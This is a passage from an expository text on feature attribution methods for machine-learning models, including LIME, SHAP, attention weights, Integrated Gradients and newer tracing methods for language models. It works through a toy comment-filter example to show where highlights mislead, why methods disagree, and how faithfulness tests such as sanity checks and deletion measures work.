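No additive formula can match all four scores, because the effect of each word depends on whether the other is present. The equal weighting spreads the error evenly, at 0.2 per comment. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's calculation gives Shapley values if a different weighting is used. This weighting gives the full comment and the empty one infinite weight, so the formula must match their scores exactly, and all the error falls on the single-word comments.

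LIME actually gives more weight to variants near the original, which can change the scores considerably. If the empty comment counts a tenth as much as each of the others, both slopes fall from 0.4 to about 0.12. As its weight approaches zero, the slopes also approach zero, which is the score occlusion gives. The ICO says more generally that nobody has settled how to define the neighbourhood of an input, and that small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations.

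The choice of features limits LIME too. For images, it usually switches patches of similar pixels on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that these patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image.

### Attention weights

Language models compute attention weights anyway, so these cost almost nothing to display. Models of this kind read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each attention step, the model computes a query vector q for the current token, plus a key vector k and a value vector v for every token it can read. The weight that token i places on token j is

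aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) ÷ Σ over m of exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The model then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. An attention weight therefore states how large a share of one step's reading went to a given token.

An attention weight does not measure how much a token affects the output. The weights at each step sum to 1, so in a short text some token always gets a fairly large weight, even if none of the tokens affects the output. A token with a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. A large model has many such steps, in parallel and in sequence, and Sundararajan and colleagues noted that information can also reach the output by other routes. Researchers have long disputed whether attention counts as an explanation.

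Some newer methods combine attention with other measures. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the flow of attention to decide which tokens could have reached the output. It multiplies the result by a score that combines the effect of masking the token with the *curvature* of the output, meaning how quickly its slope changes. Curvature can detect an influence when the slope is zero only at a single point. In the example where the output stays at 1, the curvature at x = 2 is also zero, so only masking would detect the effect.

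### From scores to a highlight

Turning the formula into coloured words on a moderator's screen takes several decisions, and the choice of baseline affects the scores most. The Shapley scores above compare "Welsh idiots" with an empty comment, but SHAP more often starts from the model's average output. If 11% of a site's comments score 0.9 and the rest 0.1, as in the previous section, the average is 0.188 and each word's score falls to 0.356. On a site about Wales where every comment contains "Welsh", the average would be 0.9, the same as this comment's score, so both words would get 0.

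For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, even when the model has recognised a black cat, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline.

Splitting words into tokens can also change their scores. Suppose the filter splits "idiots" into two tokens, "idi" and "ots", and detects the insult only when both are present. There are now three items to add and six possible orders. "Welsh" raises the score in four of them and each piece in one, so "Welsh" gets 0.8 × 4/6 = 0.53 and each piece gets 0.13. When the program adds the pieces together, "idiots" gets 0.27. The two words were tied before the split, but "Welsh" now scores twice as high as "idiots", although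 the filter's behaviour has not changed.

The program must then decide which scores to show. LIME limits the explanation to a fixed number of words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) colours the top 20% of tokens in its examples. A fixed number or percentage always produces a highlight, even when every score is close to zero. If the program uses a minimum score instead, a long text can end up with no highlights because many words each contributed a little.

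Colour scales also vary. Sundararajan and colleagues use red for positive scores in their text examples and for negative scores in their pictures of the retina. Some scales have a ceiling. In *DeltaTrace* (2026), Liang, Wu and colleagues stop deepening the colour at 2.5 nats (a logarithmic unit), which corresponds to making a text about 12 times as probable, so a word that scores 10 looks the same as one that scores 2.5. If a program adjusts the scale to the largest score in each comment, a word that scored 0.004 in one comment can look as important as a word that scored 0.4 in another.

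Showing only the top word is most misleading in the filter's case. "Idiots" and "Welsh" both score 0.4, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule. If it sorts tied words alphabetically, ignoring capitals, "idiots" comes first and "Welsh" is not highlighted. Small random errors in a sampled calculation can have the same result. The moderator then sees the same highlight as in the first section, even though the calculation correctly gave "Welsh" half the credit.

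### Scoring the words behind a written answer

A filter produces one number, but a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, so each token in the answer has its own set of attribution scores. A 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer produce 150,000 scores for the prompt alone. That is too many to read, so an analyst has to combine them.

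One common way is to treat the finished answer as a single output. The probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ over t of log P(token t | prompt, tokens before t)

As the last term shows, each token depends on both the prompt and the tokens the model has already written, which complicates scoring. Suppose a prompt reads "A bag holds 3 apples. Ann buys 4 bags. She eats 2." The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The second line takes the 12 from the first line, so a method that measures only the prompt's direct effects on the second line may find little except "She eats 2".

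Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by also scoring the influence of earlier output. Their method, CAGE, first sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each piece of output sum to 1. It then traces influence back to the prompt by multiplying the scores along each path and adding the results. In the apple example, suppose 0.7 of the influence on the last line comes from the line before it and 0.3 from "She eats 2". If the earlier line depends equally on the first two sentences of the prompt, each of those sentences gets 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The older methods, which dropped the earlier output, would have given them both 0.

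Walker and Ewetz tried this with five ways of computing the initial scores. On school mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences, CAGE spread the credit more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in every reported test that deleted the highest-scoring sentences first and measured how quickly the original answer became improbable. The drawback is that CAGE gives no score to a sentence that counted against the answer. They accept this because negative values made the totals unstable as they passed along the paths.

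In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues keep the negative scores. They run the model twice on the same finished response, once with the original prompt and once with chosen prompt tokens replaced by a marker that normally ends a text. They then divide the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Ordinary gradients would not add up to this difference, so for each operation inside the model, the method uses the slope between its values in the two runs. For the function that levels off at 1, the slope between x = 0 and x = 2 is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives the full change of 1.

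Some operations multiply two quantities that both differ between the runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace assigns the weight its own change times the average value, 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and assigns the value its own change times the average weight, 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The two shares add up to the full rise of 1. This is the same averaging over orders that produces Shapley values, applied to a single multiplication.

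On the language model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace scored best of seven methods in 10 of 13 deletion tests. FlashTrace, an earlier method from 2026 that traces influence back through a limited number of steps, did better on the three tasks that asked for several items at once. The tests replace deleted tokens with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, which may favour DeltaTrace.

Yuan and colleagues extend this kind of tracing to models that read images. Their method, VTRACE, adds up all the direct and indirect paths, with a factor that controls the weight of longer ones. In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap, which affected the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge" in the model's reasoning. Direct scores ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and including all paths ranked it 2nd.

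Words also tend to outrank image patches when a method scores them together. For a picture of two dogs that the model counted correctly, two earlier methods put no image patch among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking. VTRACE corrects for this by masking the image, the text and then both. It then uses the two-player Shapley formula to divide the total effect between image and text. Averaged over six sets of visual problems, it improved the deletion result by 18.0%. That is better evidence than the cap's new rank, which mainly shows that the highlight now matches what a person would point to.

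When an AI agent searches the web or runs programs, the results become input for its later steps. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces attributions back through earlier turns and tool results in the same recursive way.

### What a reviewer can learn from a highlight

A highlight is most useful for deciding where to look first. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the test messages. LIME's highlights for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The highlight led the developers to a problem they could not have seen from the accuracy figure, and they could then count how often the word occurred.

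Other odd patterns are worth investigating. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a question classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry model, several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the model's score and the baseline, but reviewers can easily misread it as the effect of removing the feature. "Welsh" might have a Shapley value of 0.4, yet deleting it would leave the filter's score at 0.9 rather than lower it to 0.5. A missing highlight is also weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a score of zero does not in general mean that a feature has no effect.

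An answer can be wrong even when the highlights fall on the right evidence. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. On questions that required combining several facts, the model drew on the correct facts even when its answer was wrong. A reviewer who checked only whether the highlighted passages were relevant would have accepted those answers.

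A moderator can test a suspicion by editing the input and running the model again. If "Welsh" is highlighted along with "idiots", two runs are enough to show that "Welsh" raises the score, because "Welsh choir sings tonight" scores 0.9 and "The choir sings tonight" scores 0.1. If only "idiots" is highlighted, the moderator has no reason to run this test.

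## Why a correctly computed highlight can miss the cause

Even exactly calculated attribution scores can give a moderator the wrong idea of what the filter responds to. Attribution methods reduce a model's behaviour around one input to a single number per feature, and different behaviours can produce the same numbers. Spending more computing time on the scores therefore does not show which behaviour the model has.

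### Redundant causes

Occlusion misses both causes of the score for "Welsh idiots", because either word alone is enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the same problem arises inside neural networks. Researchers often change one component at a time and check whether the output changes. This follows the philosopher David Lewis's idea that an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause. When two components are each enough to produce the output, this test systematically misses both.

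Shapley values detect redundant causes but split the credit among them. If a comment contains n words that would each be enough to raise its score from 0.1 to 0.9, the first one added gets credit for the whole rise of 0.8. Each word comes first in 1/n of the possible orders, so each gets a value of 0.8/n. In a comment with "Welsh" and nine insults, all ten words get 0.08, and a program that only highlights words with values of at least 0.1 would highlight none of them.

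A related problem is that influence does not always carry through a chain of steps. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Methods such as CAGE, which multiply influences along a path through a chatbot's earlier lines, can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the word "briefly" in a prompt makes the model write "12 apples" instead of a full sentence, and the final answer draws on that line. The method then gives "briefly" some credit for an answer the model would have reached without it.

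### Interactions

Suppose a second site's filter is meant to remove only insults aimed at Welsh people. It scores a comment 0.9 if the comment contains both an insult and the word "Welsh", and 0.1 otherwise.

| | First site's filter (either word is enough) | Second site's filter (needs both words) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "Welsh idiots" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output for "idiots" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output for "Welsh" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
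| Output for an empty comment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value of "idiots" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of "Welsh" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two filters treat "Welsh choir sings tonight" in opposite ways, but the words in "Welsh idiots" have the same Shapley values in both. In the second filter, whichever word is added last gets the full 0.8, and each word is last in half the orders. A moderator who sees both words highlighted equally cannot tell whether "Welsh" alone is enough to get a comment removed. Occlusion distinguishes the two filters because it gives each word 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

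Real decisions often depend on combinations like this. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. They point out that a raised segment in two of the leads is a sign of disease only when certain other changes accompany it. A separate score for each part of the trace leaves out that condition.

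### Unnatural inputs

Most methods score a feature by running the model on artificial inputs, where its outputs may be strange. Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two thermometers, a and b, which always agree. One version of the model outputs a, and another outputs 11a − 10b. These are equal whenever a = b, so both versions give the same output for every real pair of readings.

When both thermometers read 21 degrees, both versions output 21. With a baseline of 20 for each thermometer, a method that fills in missing readings without regard to the other thermometer gives the first version scores of 1 for a and 0 for b, and the second version scores of 11 and −10. The large scores come from invented cases in which one thermometer reads 21 and the other 20. They are accurate for those cases, which never occur.

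One repair is to fill in a missing reading with its expected value given the other reading. Either thermometer is then enough to predict the output, so each gets 0.5 in both versions. This removes the strange scores, but b now gets half the credit in a model that ignores it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a Shapley value is underdetermined unless the researcher reports how the calculation filled in missing features.

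Retraining makes correlated features even harder to rank. One training run might produce a model that relies on a, and the next might produce an equally accurate model that relies on b. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means ordering every pair of features. A ranking that reflects what each model relies on will change between training runs, while a ranking that stays the same will either be wrong about some of the models or leave the two features tied.

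When part of an image is hidden, something has to replace it. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) hid patches of satellite radar images from a model that detects floods. They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five kinds of replacement, including the darkest value in the image, an average for unflooded land, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. These choices changed the highlights and sometimes made them contradict each other. In radar images, a replacement value can have a physical meaning. Calm water usually looks dark, so darkening a patch of dry land may make it look flooded.

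### Dependence on the baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a model's estimate of risk is a person's age divided by 100. For a 40-year-old, age scores +0.4 against a baseline of 0, and −0.1 against an average age of 50. Both scores are correct, but the first compares the person with a newborn and the second with someone of average age. A highlight that shows age in red or blue usually doesn't indicate which baseline was used.

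Sarpong and Commey cite experiments on Integrated Gradients in which switching between two common baselines, zero and the mean, reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input. They don't consider this a failure if the researcher states the baseline and doesn't present the result as the only correct one. Schlegel and Hänsch describe climate-model research that deliberately used several baselines because each suited a different scientific question. That is reasonable for a researcher who chooses the baseline, but a moderator usually sees only the highlight and not the baseline used to compute it.

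### Where the model looked, but not how it used what was there

Even when a highlight falls on the right part of the input, the reader may not know which properties of that part mattered. Arends and colleagues give the example of the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat on the trace. A highlight there could refer to the bump's height, its shape, or the length of the interval that ends with it, and these can have different medical meanings. Arends and colleagues put highlights at level 1 of a scheme that runs from level 0, a bare prediction, to level 5, an expert's full account. Text highlights have the same limitation. If an explanation of an unfamiliar filter's output highlights "Welsh" in "Welsh idiots", the filter might be responding to the nationality, the capital letter or the word's position at the start.

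A feature can also matter for a reason that readers are unlikely to guess. Suppose a hospital weighs patients on a trolley, and a model calculates each patient's weight by subtracting the trolley's weight from the combined weight. Because of the subtraction, an attribution method will give the trolley's weight a negative score when the trolley is heavier than average. A reader might conclude that heavier trolleys tend to carry lighter patients, even though the two weights are unrelated.

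Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*, because it helps by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods that give suppressors importance, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance, and treats this as a defect. By the interventionist standard, giving a suppressor importance is not an error, since changing the trolley's recorded weight does change the output. The score accurately shows where the model gets its answer, but it doesn't show how the model uses the feature, and this is what the reader gets wrong.

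### The impossibility theorem

Sarpong and Commey found published papers whose authors wrote that raising a feature by one unit would change a prediction by the amount of its score. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this kind of inference, from a score to what the model would do if the feature changed a little. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
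- *Linearity* applies when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature's score must then be what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Researchers usually present them as strengths.

Two models with one feature can show the difficulty. The feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the actual input. Model A outputs the feature's value. Model B's output rises twice as fast as Model A's until the feature reaches 0.75, then falls at that same rate.

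| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 (actual input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the change in output, so the score is 1 in both cases. But someone who wants a higher output should raise the feature in model A and lower it in model B. A third model could fall from 1 to 0.5 over the first half of the range and then match model A. Its score would be 0, although near the input it behaves like model A, which has a score of 1.

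With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores. If the features don't interact, linearity extends the argument by making each feature's score depend only on that feature's own function.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its actual value and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models includes ones that behave near the input in each of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and that follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

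Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. They may use any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin. Two probabilities measure how good the rule is. *Specificity* is the chance of correctly answering "rising", for whichever rising model the rule handles worst. *Sensitivity* is the chance of correctly answering "falling", for the worst falling model. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee more:

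specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Because models A and B have the same score, any rule based only on that score must give the answer "rising" with the same probability p for both. The rule is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities add up to 1. The proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours the user might want to distinguish, including "the feature matters" and "the feature does not matter".

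This result covers the worst case, and models like B may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case. For a simple family of one-feature curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

### The experiments and the remedy

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in ordinary trained models, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The tables covered wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone, a shellfish. The images showed handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained the networks' outputs for 20 test cases.

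They compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of an input. The first task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which someone seeking recourse would want to know. The second was to decide whether the output was sensitive to the feature. A developer might ask this about a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, which a model ought to ignore. To find the right answers, they moved each feature through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output.

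SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but none did so reliably. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set each feature to its minimum rather than to zero, but nobody could have known this in advance.

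Both tasks concern small changes near the input, which favours gradients and LIME. SHAP would do perfectly if the task were to divide the difference between this output and the average among the features. But people also use SHAP for questions like those in the experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 article in *Nature* in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion for cancer trials had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem shows that the scores could not establish this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

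Their remedy is to ask the model directly. A user who wants to know whether a feature matters can change it many times and look at the outputs. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the feature, and that the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen runs, the test never reports an effect that isn't there, and the chance of detecting a real one is at least

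1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.6, so five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would give a detection rate above 90%. The user also needs a value for L, which may not be available for a large network. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the method as a simple starting point, since a test designed for a particular question could need far fewer runs.

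### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not both complete and linear. Gradients succeed when the question is about a small enough change. The theorem also does not apply when the user knows the model is linear, since all the methods then recover its behaviour. It assumes features with a continuous range of values. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem therefore does not cover the two comment filters, although they also behave differently despite having identical scores.

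*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the pessimistic result to other methods. In the paper, an explanation is *informative* if knowing it, in addition to the output, rules out some combinations of outputs that the model could otherwise give for a sample of other cases. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is smooth, because the slope at one point is compatible with any outputs at other points, however near. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change.

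SHAP is similarly uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited. It is uninformative even for additive models if the curve for each feature can be arbitrarily complicated. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models, apart from subtracting an average. But knowing what age contributed to the output for a 40-year-old reveals nothing about its contribution for a 41-year-old if the curve can jump between the two.

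These results mean that a user can't safely draw conclusions about other cases from an explanation of a complex model alone, although such explanations are not always false. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying further information with the explanation, such as how stable the model is near the input. They see less of a problem when developers use explanations to look for bugs, because developers can check what they find. A person who receives an explanation of a legal or medical decision often can't check it.

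### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same output, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not expect the scores themselves to match. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

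Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed severely about a model that sorted news stories by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 highest-scoring words had the same rank in both lists. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants.

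For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Many chose a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent (33%), or because they thought LIME and SHAP suited tabular data (23%). Another 32% chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, so they judged faithfulness by plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve them, and only 14% suggested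 measuring faithfulness.

More recent measurements are also discouraging. Arends and colleagues applied 12 methods to 90 networks that detected nine heart conditions and rhythms. The networks were accurate, scoring a positive trace above a negative one more than 95% of the time. Closely related methods sometimes agreed well, with a correlation of up to 0.96, but different families of methods consistently agreed poorly. The same method also gave different results for networks that differed only in their random starting values, with an average correlation of 0.52.

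Attributions can also vary with the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could receive substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. An organisation that replaces one model with another may therefore give people different reasons for the same decisions.

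### Why disagreement need not be an error

Methods can disagree because they measure different things. Occlusion correctly gives "Welsh" a score of 0 because deleting that word from "Welsh idiots" would not have changed the model's output. The Shapley method divides the credit between the two words and gives "Welsh" 0.4.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods differ in which region of inputs they cover and how they measure error. The paper proves that no method can be best for every region. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to two further choices: how a method divides up interactions, and how it fills in missing features. The second choice can matter even for a feature with no interactions, if that feature is correlated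 with another, as in the thermometer example.

Sarpong and Commey therefore propose checks before treating a disagreement between two methods as a finding about the model. Both methods should explain the same output in the same units, such as words or pixels. They should also use the same baseline and fill in missing features the same way. The analyst should rule out sampling error by comparing each result with a longer calculation. Any difference that remains is worth reporting.

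This means that in many cases the methods are not wrong, but it doesn't help a user who has no precise question. Someone who asks only "which words mattered?" will get several correct answers and have no basis for choosing among them.

### Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

For both comment filters, Integrated Gradients, an equally weighted LIME and Shapley values all give each word of "Welsh idiots" a score of 0.4. An analyst who ran all three would get the same scores each time and still not know whether "Welsh" alone is enough to get a comment removed.

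Methods can also agree simply because they share most of their calculation. In the heart study, the two methods with a correlation of 0.96 were variants that both average gradients between a baseline and the input. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately, using the training method in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which lets them control how much explanation methods disagree. Researchers have also built biased models whose standard explanations looked harmless.

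## Testing whether an explanation names the real cause

Nobody has a list of the true causes of a large model's outputs, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. The simplest tests compare the words an explanation highlights with the words people consider important, without running the model. More demanding tests delete words from the input, retrain the model, build a known cause into it, or change its internal state. Tests that involve the model less can generally establish less about causes.

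### Agreement with human highlights

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven text datasets, including film reviews and reports of medical trials, in which annotators had marked the evidence for the correct answer. One of its measures divides the number of words marked by both the annotator and the explanation method by the number marked by at least one of them. If the annotator marks "utter idiots" and the method marks only "idiots", the result is ½. Another measure, AUPRC, suits methods that score every word. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the words annotators marked come near the top of the method's ranking.

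For *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), annotators labelled 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. In the hateful and offensive posts, they also marked the words that justified the label, usually five or six per post. Mathew and colleagues then trained the same neural network design twice, once on the labels alone and once also to make its attention weights resemble the human marks. The extra training raised the weights' agreement with those marks, measured by AUPRC, from 0.643 to 0.841. But deleting the five words with the highest weights lowered the network's confidence in its label by 0.278 without the extra training and by 0.281 with it. The extra training therefore made the highlights much more plausible but barely increased the highlighted words' influence on the output.

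This can happen because the agreement score depends only on the two sets of marked words, not on the model. Suppose an annotator, following the site's policy, marks only "idiots" in "Welsh idiots". A highlight on "idiots" then gets a perfect score of 1, while a highlight on both words gets ½, even though the filter relied on both. HateXplain's annotators marked nothing in normal posts, so when a filter wrongly removes a harmless comment, there is no human highlight to compare with the explanation.

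People also disagree about which words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49 between HateXplain's annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one post about immigration, all three annotators marked "islamic" but only one marked "idiot". That annotator called the post offensive, and the other two called it hate speech.

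### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if the training is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient method gives the two features scores of w₁ and w₂. These are the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing them changes the explanation.

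"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively one layer after another, or in a single layer while the rest stay fixed, and compares each new explanation with the original. The second compares explanations from a network trained on the correct labels with those from a network trained on random labels, which cannot have learned what the images show.

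*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the network had learned from correct labels or random ones. A program that traced the outline of the zero could produce such a map without using the network, so the map is no evidence of what the network learned.

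An unfaithful method can pass these checks. If a method calculated every attribution score correctly and then reversed its sign, its explanations would still change when the model's weights changed, so it would pass. But it would report everything that raised the model's output as having lowered it.

Some failures are also open to doubt. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps numerically as well as by eye, and some numerical measures distinguished maps that looked nearly the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's outcome depends on the data. One likely reason is that an image of a single digit on a plain background has little else to highlight. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The maps highlighted the object each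 network was trained to recognise and looked different from a random network's map. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both passed this version, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

### Deleting the highlighted words

Deletion tests ask whether the highlighted words affect the output for this particular input. ERASER has two, which use the probability m(x) that the model gives to its original answer for an input x. If r is the set of highlighted words, then

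sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency is how much the predicted probability falls when only the highlighted words remain, so a *low* value is good. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those words are deleted, so a *high* value is good.

The table shows both tests applied to "Welsh idiots", with the filter's score as the probability. It includes the second site's filter, which gives a high score only if a comment contains both an insult and "Welsh".

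| Filter | Highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | "idiots" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Either word is enough | both words | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Needs both words | "idiots" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Needs both words | both words | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

For the first site's filter, the highlight on "idiots" passes the sufficiency test, because that word alone still scores 0.9. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because "Welsh" keeps the score at 0.9 after "idiots" is removed. A moderator who ran only the sufficiency test would accept the highlight. The comprehensiveness test shows that the highlight leaves out a cause, but not which one.

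A highlight on both words does equally well with either filter, so these tests can't show whether one word would have been enough. Sun describes explanations that can show this by scoring pairs of words instead of single words. A simple version adds the outputs for the full comment and the empty one, then subtracts the outputs for each of the two words alone. The first filter's score is 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, which means that each word makes the other redundant. The second filter's is 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, because a high output requires both words.

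Evaluators must also control the length of the highlight, since highlighting the whole comment always gives the best possible result. DeYoung and colleagues suggest highlighting as many words as people marked on average. For methods that score every word, they instead average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. This gave the following results for one network on film reviews.

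| Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability the most. This drop, called comprehensiveness, was larger for LIME than for attention on all seven datasets, although attention agreed better with people on five of them. On a set of common-sense questions, LIME's scores agreed with people less than random scores did (0.544 compared with 0.594), but deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's probability by 0.223, compared with 0.072 for random words.

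Mathew and colleagues found the same split in the network whose attention they had trained to match human marks. Its attention weights scored 0.841 on AUPRC and 0.281 on comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.685 and 0.343 on the same network. On BERT, a larger network they had trained the same way, LIME did better on both measures.

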